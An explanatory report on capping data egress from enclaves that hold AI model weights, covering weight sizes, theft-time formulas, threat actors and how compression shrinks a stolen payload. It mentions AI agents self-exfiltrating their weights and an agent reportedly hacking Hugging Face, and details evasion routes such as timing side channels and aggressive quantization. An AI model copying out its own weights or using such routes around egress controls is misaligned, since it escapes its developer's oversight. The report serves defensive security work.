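# Limiting how much data can leave an environment that holds AI model weights

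## Model weights, enclaves and the idea of an export limit

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and almost everything it can do depends on a long list of numbers called its weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Each number is a parameter, and the leading models of 2026 have trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights so that people can do this. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send questions to those servers and receive answers.

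This makes it hard for outside researchers to examine a closed model. The developer could give them a copy of the weights, which it could never be sure of getting back, or leave them with the customers' interface, which shows little of how the model works. A third option is for the researchers to work with the weights inside a closed computing environment, called an enclave. The developer then limits the amount of egress, the usual word for data leaving the enclave by network cable, memory stick or any other route. The proposal depends on a difference in size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), while a table of test scores fills a few kilobytes. If the limit is well above what the research needs to send out and well below the size of the model, researchers can export their results without the weights being able to leave.

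### Why anyone would steal weights

Producing the weights of a leading model takes computing power, data and years of research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

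A stolen copy also runs without the developer's safeguards, because the filters that block dangerous answers and the systems that monitor for misuse run on the developer's servers. The developer cannot recall the copy either. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

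A rival can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limiting what leaves a research enclave does not prevent distillation, because the answers go out through the ordinary customer interface.

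### Working beside the weights

Researchers can do many studies through the customer interface, such as measuring how often a model refuses requests or how well it writes code. Other studies need access to the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct how a model computes its answers, requires reading the intermediate values produced as the model runs. Fine-tuning is further training that alters the weights, and a researcher might use it to find out whether a little extra training brings back behaviour that the developer had trained away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the operations that need direct access to weights.

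An interpretability researcher needs a program that can read the weights and needs to see what the program finds, but does not need a personal copy of the weights. As RAND observed, most uses do not require flexible reading of the full weights, so a developer can make copying hard by putting an interface between the user and the weights. The "Weight Enclaves" that Thiergart and colleagues describe work on this principle. Each sits in a single building, inside a network with no outside connections, and runs only software that the organisation has tested and approved. The design is for a developer's own operations, but a visiting researcher could work under the same arrangement.

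In this report, an enclave is the whole environment, including its machines, network, people and exits. When RAND's guide to baseline security controls recommends a "secure enclave", it uses another meaning from computer security, a protected region in which a computer processes data under cryptographic keys.

Letting outsiders in adds security risk. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. RAND itself thought more constrained interfaces would considerably ease the conflict between access and security, and an enclave for visitors relies on that being true.

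### How big the weights are

The size of the weights follows from two numbers, the count of parameters and the bits that each one occupies:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Uncompressed model weights commonly use 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1 terabyte.

The number of bits per parameter depends on the format chosen. Parameter counts are harder to find because closed developers do not disclose them. The best disclosed figure for a model near the frontier comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning roughly 3 trillion parameters, and reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports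 that Moonshot has since put the weights online for anyone to download. Those weights no longer need guarding, but the parameter count still shows what size of model now performs at about that level.

Only estimates exist for the size of closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) bases its estimates on recall of obscure facts, which a model must store because it cannot work them out by reasoning. Li tested models of known size on 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity, fitted the relation between score and parameter count, and used it to estimate the size of closed models. Li calls the signal coarse and reports ranges. For models with heavy safety training, the figures are lower bounds because refusals reduce the score. Thompson reproduces Li's central estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

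An older estimate points to much smaller models. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI estimated from the speed and price of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the model had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, which is perhaps an eighth of GPT-4's size. A new model can therefore be smaller than its predecessor, and an export limit that suits one may be far too loose for the next.

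| Model | Parameters | Basis | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | disclosed by Moonshot AI | 6 TB | 1.5 TB |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2 to 28.7) | Li's estimate from factual recall | 19 TB (6 to 57) | 5 TB (1.6 to 14) |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion (0.1 to 0.4) | Epoch AI's estimate from speed and price | 0.4 TB (0.2 to 0.8) | 0.1 TB (0.05 to 0.2) |

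Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to confirming this scale. Its February 2026 risk report refers to protecting "multi-terabyte model weights" but gives no parameter count. Multiple terabytes is a fair working figure for a leading closed model today, and the public evidence doesn't support a more exact one.

### Limiting the rate and limiting the total

An export limit can be an egress cap, which restricts the rate at which data leaves (for example, in gigabytes per day), or an information budget, which restricts the total that may leave over the life of a project or of the model.

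Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 400 days to remove a 4-terabyte model, but the cap by itself would not stop them from finishing. A total budget of 400 gigabytes would stop the thief at a tenth of the model, however long they waited, but it would let them take all 400 gigabytes on the first night, before anyone had looked at a log. A developer can impose both limits, and probably has to for a small or heavily compressed model.

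The published proposals emphasize different limits. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, is mainly about limiting the total amount of data that leaves. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) focus on a daily cap, which gives the developer's security staff time to notice a theft and stop it.

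How tight either limit can be depends on who is using the model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that OpenAI sends its customers 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 terabyte in size. A cap loose enough for that traffic would let an intruder who controlled the whole channel take the model in a day. One reader of the post argued for higher figures, 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data center per day and 1 to 10 terabytes of weights, which leaves the ratio of daily text to model size about the same.

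An export limit can be much tighter for a small research team than for a company serving millions of customers. Rinberg et al. estimate that a research team's egress is 5 gigabytes a week, based on the habits of about 20 colleagues in AI safety. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take 200 weeks to leave, or nearly four years, and a 4-terabyte model would take over fifteen years. The estimate covers queries to models and the use of coding agents, but not the large internal recordings that interpretability work can generate, so it may well be too low for the people who most need an enclave. An enclave's operator can also hold back one researcher's files for a few days while investigating an unusual spike in traffic, whereas a company cannot easily stop answering its customers.

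Greenblatt had already suggested separating the two groups. He proposed an inner data center that holds the weights, an intermediate one next to it where approved researchers work, and an outer one that serves the public, with a limit at each boundary. He mainly had a lab's own staff in mind, but he added that a developer might also subsidise heavy outside users to work in the intermediate data center if their data did not need to leave.

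### Whom the limit is meant to stop

The obvious threat is an outside intruder. RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and judged that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. An export limit is attractive because, in many of these attacks, the intruder still has to get the data out. If the device that enforces the limit stays secure, the rest of the system can be compromised without the model leaving through that channel.

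A dishonest insider already has access that an intruder would have to gain. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Anthropic's February 2026 report says its current protections are not meant to withstand "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. A visiting researcher in an enclave could meet that definition on their first day.

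Insiders can also do harm without exporting anything. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models, including one of Anthropic's most capable, outside their assigned work. No weights were taken, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so an export limit measured in terabytes would not have stopped them.

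Carelessness can also expose weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that weights get stolen. The easiest case for a cap is a researcher who tries to export a folder of results and forgets that it contains a saved copy of the model, because the transfer fails to complete.

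The last actor is the model itself. Developers increasingly run models as agents that write and execute code, and an agent with access to its own weights might try to send them elsewhere. Anthropic lists this self-exfiltration among the risk pathways in its report, but states that it had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. The worry grew in July 2026 after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). Hacking another company is different from self-exfiltration but requires some of the same skills. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider and expect most defences against states to work against it too, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

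### From RAND's levels to the SL5 standard

RAND published an interim report on securing weights in 2023. Greenblatt argued in a February 2024 post that model weights, unlike most secrets, are so large that a limit on uploads might protect them even on fully compromised servers. RAND published its full study later that year, based on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It introduced five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

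| Level | Attackers | Measures that bear on exports |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate, enforced in hardware |
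| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, and rules that keep even authorised people from carrying out large amounts of data |

Limits on output rate first appear at the fourth level. RAND reports "heated debate" about them among the experts. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought they would be both ineffective and crippling. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind, since a rate far too low for a public service might be enough for twenty researchers.

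Anthropic was the first leading developer to announce such controls, saying it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place along with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) gives the date of the announcement as May 22, 2025. The controls are part of one of the company's own safety levels, and the protections at that level are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

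Thiergart and colleagues addressed those attackers in March 2026 with a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's fifth level, which RAND had called unachievable in 2024. They assume an operation equivalent to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, and they rely on a physical limit on outgoing data if other defences fail. They want AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on what must start now, such as buildings and specialised hardware.

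## How a limit on exported bits protects the weights

The draft standard can fall back on a physical limit because such a limit keeps working when an attacker controls every machine behind it. The reason is a matter of counting. B bits can take 2^B different values, so an outsider who receives B bits can tell apart at most 2^B possibilities. Suppose the weights are a string of n bits and, as far as the outsider knows, every such string is equally likely. The outsider has one best guess for each value that might arrive, so at most 2^B of the 2^n possible strings can ever come up as a guess. The chance of recovering the right one is at most

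2^B ÷ 2^n = 2^(B−n)

A thief who is missing 100 bits has to guess them, and would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. But a model with 100 wrong bits would probably still run well, so n has to be the size of the payload, the smallest set of bits that would give an outsider a useful copy.

The limit holds regardless of which software the attacker has altered, how they encode the data or how much computing power they have. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who hears twenty yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most about a million objects (2^20), however good the questions are. Similarly, an accomplice outside the enclave can send in any amount of data or instructions and still learn no more than the outgoing bits allow.

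*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a server that answers customers. It models theft as a game in which an attacker who controls the server receives a random n-bit string, which stands in for the weights, and has to pass it to an accomplice inside the model's answers. A checking program, the "warden", blocks answers that look wrong. If the warden lets through S different answers, the accomplice recovers the string with probability at most S ÷ 2^n. An export cap is a warden that checks only length.

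### What the bound takes for granted

B has to include every bit that leaves, by any route. Rinberg and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot signal through the timing of messages, upload the weights from a developer's laptop, or steal the hardware. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post lists physical routes that would remain even if the data leaving over the cable were measured perfectly. These include staff carrying out storage devices, drilling through the walls, and a small robot, hidden in the building during construction, that digs its way out with the data.

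These routes differ greatly in how much data they can carry. A portable drive can hold a whole 4-terabyte model, so anyone who carries one out unsearched defeats the cap. Message timing carries much less. A sender who can choose which of 1,024 milliseconds to send a message in can hide 10 extra bits in each message that a byte counter misses. Over a million messages, that comes to 1.25 megabytes, about a thousandth of a 1-gigabyte daily cap. Greenblatt thought a developer could keep such side channels negligible, but noted that this might require securing the computers that operate the cable as well as the meter that measures its traffic.

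The bound also protects only information that the outsider does not already have. Rinberg and colleagues avoid this issue by treating the weights as random bits. But real weights contain patterns that a thief can use to compress the file before sending it, so the relevant size is its compressed size.

A thief might also train a smaller imitation of the model on the developer's own machines and export the imitation. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many processors for a long time. He also thought it was not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere. His reasoning is a little weaker in a research enclave, where a visitor with permission to fine-tune has a legitimate reason to run training jobs. The operator would have to notice that the job was too large or of the wrong kind.

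### From bits to days

Let N be the number of parameters and q the bits per parameter after compression, so that the payload is Nq bits. Let u be the usable share, the fraction of exported bits that someone could turn to carrying weights without anyone noticing. Once B bits have left the enclave, the part of the payload that can have gone with them is at most

uB ÷ (Nq)

and at an export rate of R bits a day, the whole payload takes at least

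Nq ÷ (uR) days

A model with 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each has a payload of 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. If the enclave exports 1 gigabyte a day and the thief can use all of it (u = 1), the theft takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. A total budget of 50 gigabytes would, by the first formula, allow at most 5% of the model to leave.

The developer chooses N and R, but the thief can influence q. Halving q halves the time needed to steal the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines this danger.

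The value of u depends on how well the developer can detect misuse. Setting u = 1 gives a guaranteed minimum, while any lower value depends on evidence about detection. For a public service, u is probably lower because, as Greenblatt pointed out, an attacker would have to fake a huge amount of traffic or hide bits in real answers, and customers would notice if those answers became strange. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reply was that the estimate is easy to adjust, since an attacker who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. For customer text, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the usable share is below 0.5% if a second server rechecks a sample of the answers.

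A cap also has to be higher than normal traffic to allow for busy days, and the unused capacity is the easiest part for a thief to use. If a research team exports 100 megabytes on a typical day under a cap of 1 gigabyte, a thief could add 900 megabytes without displacing any legitimate results. A log would show the jump in volume, but someone would have to read the log to notice it. It seems safer to choose the cap as if a thief could use all of it (u = 1) and to treat any lower value of u as a safety margin.

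The time formula also assumes that pieces copied on different days fit together. Greenblatt suggested disrupting this by regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which changes the weights file but not the model's answers. The thief would then have to put each day's piece back into a common order, or export more data. A thief with enough storage inside the enclave could avoid this by saving one copy of the weights and exporting from it.

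### Choosing the cap

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, for example because the attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, so security staff have a chance to find and stop it. A slow theft lasts months or years, and the model may no longer be worth having by the end.

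In the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg says the cap is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, while monitoring and response are meant to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones. Monitoring slows theft because a thief who knows that someone is watching has to stay below the level that would raise an alarm, and so takes less each day.

For a payload of 1 terabyte and a thief who can use every exported bit, the figures are:

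| Export rate | Time to take the whole payload | Share gone after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 3% |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 30% |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | all |
| 1 TB a day | 1 day | all |

A developer can work backwards from how quickly its staff would catch a theft. Suppose D days pass between the first stolen byte and the moment someone cuts the connection, and the developer can tolerate losing a share s of the payload by then. The cap must satisfy

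R ≤ sNq ÷ (uD)

If staff need 30 days to stop a theft and can tolerate losing 10% of a 1-terabyte payload, the cap is 3.3 gigabytes a day. Leaving the tolerated loss out of the calculation would raise the cap to 33 gigabytes a day. The full theft would then take 30 days, and staff who stopped it on day 29 would have saved almost none of the payload.

Some thefts go unnoticed altogether. Against those, the cap has to make the theft last until the model is outdated. If that takes L days, then

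R ≤ Nq ÷ (uL)

At 1.4 gigabytes a day, stealing the same payload would take two years, which is Rinberg's example of a slow theft. The developer should use the lower of the two results, and a cap of 1 gigabyte a day satisfies both limits.

L is the hardest of these quantities to set. A rival company loses interest in a model once better ones are on sale, but someone who wants help with weapons may still find a two-year-old model useful until they can get the same help elsewhere, for instance from a model that anyone can download. A developer worried mainly about misuse should therefore choose a longer L than one worried mainly about competitors, or add a limit on the total number of bits exported.

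### Greenblatt's case for public services

Greenblatt asked whether a company could serve all its customers for as long as a model is in use and still send out less data than the weights contain. This is a harder problem than limiting the data that leaves a research enclave.

Greenblatt argued that a company using far more computing power to answer questions than to train its model would gain more by training a better one. He therefore expected a top model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from a training budget by using about twenty tokens of text per parameter. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens in service and the number of parameters might be "in the same ballpark".

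That conclusion holds only in the lower part of his range, since a model that handled as many tokens in service as in training would handle twenty for every parameter. But two other points support it. Most of those are tokens the model reads, which do not have to leave the data center, and the company can compress the answers it sends out.

He tried the idea on an imagined GPT-6. Starting from 1 terabyte for GPT-4 and assuming a tenfold increase with each generation, he estimated its size at 100 terabytes. He then supposed that the model wrote a 100,000-token book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, which he called optimistic, the books would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. The proposal depended heavily on compression, because at 2 bytes per token the uncompressed books would fill 1,600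 terabytes, sixteen times the model's size.

Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, guarantee that attackers would have to get past the data center's physical security to take the weights. He estimated a roughly 60% chance that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had written the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion.

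### How the 2024 assumptions have held up

Models take in far more tokens than they produce. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the company, which relays requests to models from many developers. Most of the traffic now comes from AI agents, which send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. In October 2026, input made up 99% of the tokens in agents' requests.

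The total has grown so much, though, that 1% of it is still a lot of text. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Google's interfaces for software developers processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. If between 1% and 10% of those tokens are output, at 2 bytes each, Google sends out between 0.9 and 9 terabytes of text a day through these interfaces alone.

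This fits the 2026 estimate that a large provider emits about one model's worth of text a day, although its derivation contains an arithmetic error. A footnote in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* starts from 1 trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, counts half of them as output and multiplies by four to represent OpenAI. It converts 1 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each into 500 gigabytes, but the correct product is 2 terabytes, so its assumptions give 4 terabytes of output a day. But half is much too high a share for output. At 10%, the result is 0.8 terabytes a day, close to the published figure.

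Greenblatt's forecast of the traffic was also fairly good. At its current rate, Google would generate between 80 and 840 trillion output tokens in six months across all its models. His two figures for GPT-6 were 200 trillion in six months and the 800 trillion of the imagined books. His forecast of model size was weaker. His 10 terabytes for GPT-5 is in line with Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, but there is no public evidence of a 100-terabyte model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 to 6 terabytes, performs close to the leading closed models.

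Traffic is near the forecast but models are much smaller than expected, so a public service can no longer expect to keep its lifetime output below the size of the model. Even by a low estimate, Google's interfaces send out more than 300 terabytes of text a year. Compressing that to 0.1 bits per token would reduce it to about 2 terabytes, roughly the size of one model, but the small experiment in Greenblatt's post only got below 1 bit per token. His 25% estimate now looks too high for a service of this size. The 60% estimate looks more accurate, and Anthropic has considered bandwidth limits useful enough to introduce them.

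If a provider spreads its traffic evenly over ten data centers, each one sends out a tenth of the text and can have a cap ten times tighter. The tighter caps help against an intruder who has broken into only one site. An intruder in all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which is the fast theft that Rinberg and colleagues describe. That theft is limited by the sum of the caps.

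### Why research access has a better ratio

According to Rinberg and colleagues, the attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to make an extremely large number of calls to the model every day. A research enclave removes most of that advantage. A team that exports 5 gigabytes a week sends out data equal to about 0.07% of the size of a 1-terabyte model each day, compared with roughly 100% for a large provider.

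The ratio should also hold up better over time. A provider's exports grow with every new customer, but a research team can run a hundred times as many experiments without exporting a hundred times as much data, because people only need to read a summary of the results and the raw outputs can stay inside.

This advantage disappears if the researchers rely on an AI assistant that runs outside the enclave, because everything the assistant reads would then count as egress. OpenRouter found that the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens in October 2026, and the typical gap between requests was 8.5 seconds. At 2 bytes per token, one agent running continuously at that pace would send out about 1.7 gigabytes a day. That is more than the cap in the worked example, so an enclave with a tight cap needs to run its assistants inside.

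### A private adapter on a public model

The counting argument gives far less protection when most of the model is already public. An organisation can take a public base model and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to specialise it for some task. If only the adapter is secret, it is all an attacker has to export.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a 100-megabyte adapter, which would take 2.4 hours to export at 1 gigabyte a day. Adapters commonly range from 10 to 200 megabytes, so at an ordinary research team's 0.7 gigabytes a day, a thief would need between 20 minutes and 7 hours to steal one. A cap that protects a 1-terabyte model for 1,000 days would protect any of these adapters for less than a day.

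Tightening the cap does not help much. For the theft of a 100-megabyte adapter to take 1,000 days, the enclave's exports would have to be capped at 100 kilobytes a day, which is smaller than many chart files. If the theft had to take only 30 days, the cap could be 3.3 megabytes a day, enough for tables and short reports but not much else.

An adapter for a closed model is useless to an outsider who lacks the base model, but this protects the adapter only while the base stays secret. If one version of a closed model leaks, a thief who wants the next version needs only the differences between the two. If the developer made the new version by adding an adapter to the old one, the thief could export those differences in an afternoon.

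## How far compression shrinks a model

A whole model takes far longer to export than an adapter, but compression reduces the difference. A model compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 2 can be exported in an eighth of the time.

Companies also want small weights, because a model that generates text for a few users at a time spends most of that time moving weights from memory to the processor. Halving the bits per weight therefore roughly doubles the speed. As a result, much of the relevant research is public, and it is a good guide to how small a useful copy can get, though it probably overestimates the minimum size. A company needs weights that its chips can unpack at full speed for every token, while a thief can unpack the file once, slowly, and then train the copy further to repair the damage from compression.

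### Recoding the numbers without loss

Most 16-bit weights use the BF16 format. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and seven bits hold the mantissa, which sets its exact value within that size. Signs and mantissas look random, but exponents do not, because most weights in a trained model are similar in size. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the seven most common of the 256 possible exponents covered more than 95% of the weights.

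A code can save space by giving shorter labels to more common exponents. Suppose half the weights have one exponent, a quarter have another, and two more exponents account for an eighth each. The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 then take 1.75 bits on average instead of eight. The exponents in real models need about 2.6 bits each. Adding the sign and mantissa gives 10.6 bits per weight, a compression ratio of 0.66.

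Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, came close to that limit. Their format, Dynamic-Length Float, shrank Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B by about 32%, from 812 to 551 gigabytes, without changing its outputs. *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch, describes a similar system at the network company Cloudflare. That system shrinks Llama 3.1 8B by only about 22%, because it compresses just one type of layer, which holds roughly two-thirds of the weights.

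Weights already stored in 8 bits can be compressed less. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the theoretical limit for lossless coding near 4.67 bits per weight. Lossless coding would give a thief a modest gain without changing the weights, shrinking a 4-terabyte model to about 2.7 terabytes. Any further reduction requires changing them.

### Rounding each number

Quantization stores each weight less precisely. On a scale that runs from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.2314 becomes 0.2. The scale has 16 values, so four bits are enough to pick one. Different parts of a model need different scales, so a typical format also stores one 16-bit scale factor for every 128 weights, which adds 0.125 bits per weight.

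At about 4 bits per weight, the loss is so small that developers now release their best open models this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. Moonshot also rounded the weights during fine-tuning, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. The model scores 67.5% on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, compared with 67.0% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights. If a developer of closed models does the same, a thief who finds the copy used to run the model starts with weights already compressed to about 4 bits.

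Rounding the weights further makes a model substantially worse. prism-ml's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* compares versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 15 tests. The 16-bit original averages 85.07. A version labeled "4-bit", which actually uses 5.2 bits per weight, averages 84.99, and one labeled "2-bit", which actually uses 2.8, averages 72.73.

The loss varies widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. The 2.8-bit version's score falls only from 93.4 to 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but from 93.3 to 57.5 on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Testing a compressed copy only on general knowledge would therefore make it seem much less damaged than it is.

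Very low-bit copies of the largest models also exist, though with less testing. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* stores most of Kimi K3 at an average of 2.5 bits per parameter. QuantTrio left the remaining layers at higher precision, so the whole file averages about 2.8 bits per parameter and takes up 965 gigabytes. QuantTrio confirmed that the copy generates text but claims no test results for it. The conversion took about 40 minutes on eight processors, and a developer monitoring its own machines would find a job that short much harder to notice than a training run.

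### Rounding numbers in groups

Rounding each weight separately wastes bits, and the waste becomes significant below 3 bits per weight. A compressor can instead round several weights together using a codebook, a list of typical groups of weights. It replaces each group in the model with the index of the closest entry. If the codebook has 256 entries of four weights each, an 8-bit index represents four weights, or 2 bits per weight.

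The codebook itself takes up space. *BARQ* (2026) counts it with this formula:

bits per weight = log₂(K) ÷ d + K × d × b ÷ l + 16 ÷ g

K is the number of entries in the codebook, d the number of weights in each entry, b the number of bits used to store each number in the codebook, l the number of model weights that share the codebook, and g the number that share a 16-bit scale factor. With K = 256, d = 4, b = 8, l = 65,536 and g = 128, the total is 2 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 2.25 bits per weight. If a million weights share the codebook, it adds only about 0.008 bits per weight.

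Trellis codes, the strongest recent methods at 2 bits per weight, get the effect of a huge codebook without storing one. The decoder reads a 16-bit window of the file to produce one weight, then moves the window along by only 2 bits for the next. Each weight therefore depends on 16 bits but adds only 2 to the file. Compressing is harder than decoding because it requires searching for a sequence of bits whose overlapping windows all decode to nearly the right values.

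*Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) measures how close such a code comes to the theoretical optimum. Standard preprocessing makes the weights behave approximately like independent draws from a bell curve. For draws of that kind, a code with K bits per weight has an average squared error of at least 4^(−K) times the variance of the weights, or 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits. At that size, the best method that rounds weights one at a time has the same error as an ideal 3.36-bit code. Balın's code matches an ideal 3.93-bit code, so a better code could save at most 0.07 bits per weight. Amazon has built the decoder into its Trainium 4 chip.

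*CurveTQ* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trellis code that gives priority to the weights whose errors matter most to the model's output. The table shows average scores from both papers for models that were not retrained after compression. The *CurveTQ* figures are for 3.29 and 2.29 bits, counting all the extra data the decoder needs.

| Model | Source | 16 bits | 4 bits | About 3 bits | About 2 bits |
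|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balın | 71.4 | 71.3 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balın | 77.1 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ding and colleagues | 63.2 | – | 60.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ding and colleagues | 62.0 | – | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Ding and colleagues | 70.2 | – | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ding and colleagues | 71.3 | – | – | 68.2 |

At around 2 bits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4 points in Balın's tests and 9 in those of Ding and colleagues, who used slightly more bits. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference. Balın used five short multiple-choice tests, while Ding and colleagues included tasks where the model had to write out a solution or follow detailed instructions.

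Larger models lose less performance when compressed. At 2.29 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model in the table dropped 10 points and the 32-billion-parameter model dropped 4. A leading closed model is about a hundred times larger than the 32-billion-parameter model, so it may well lose less at 2 bits than any model in the table.

Ordinary rounding to about 2 bits per weight doesn't work. Ding and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 2.25 bits per weight with GPTQ, a widely used method. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.7 to 530. With their own method, it rose to 9.2.

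### Models built for one or two bits

Trellis codes are already close to optimal, so better coding alone will not compress a model much below 2 bits per weight at an acceptable error. Going lower requires finding different weights that do the same job.

Ternary models limit each weight to −1, 0 or +1. If the three values are equally common, each weight carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. Five ternary weights fit in one byte, because they have 243 possible combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. Binary models limit each weight to two values and need 1 bit per weight.

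The company PrismML derived both kinds from Qwen3.6-27B. Its ternary version, at 1.71 bits with scale factors, averages 80.5 on the 15 tests, or 94.6% of the original's score. Its binary version, at 1.125 bits, averages 76.1, or 89.5%. Both score higher than the much larger conventional 2.8-bit version.

The ternary model loses performance on different tasks than ordinary rounding does. It stays within two points of the original on mathematics but loses six or seven on knowledge, instruction following and using software tools. According to prism-ml, the release is also not yet a strong choice for long coding tasks in which a model edits many files and tests its own work. These tasks are among the most valuable things a leading model does, so the 94.6% figure may overstate what a buyer of stolen weights would get.

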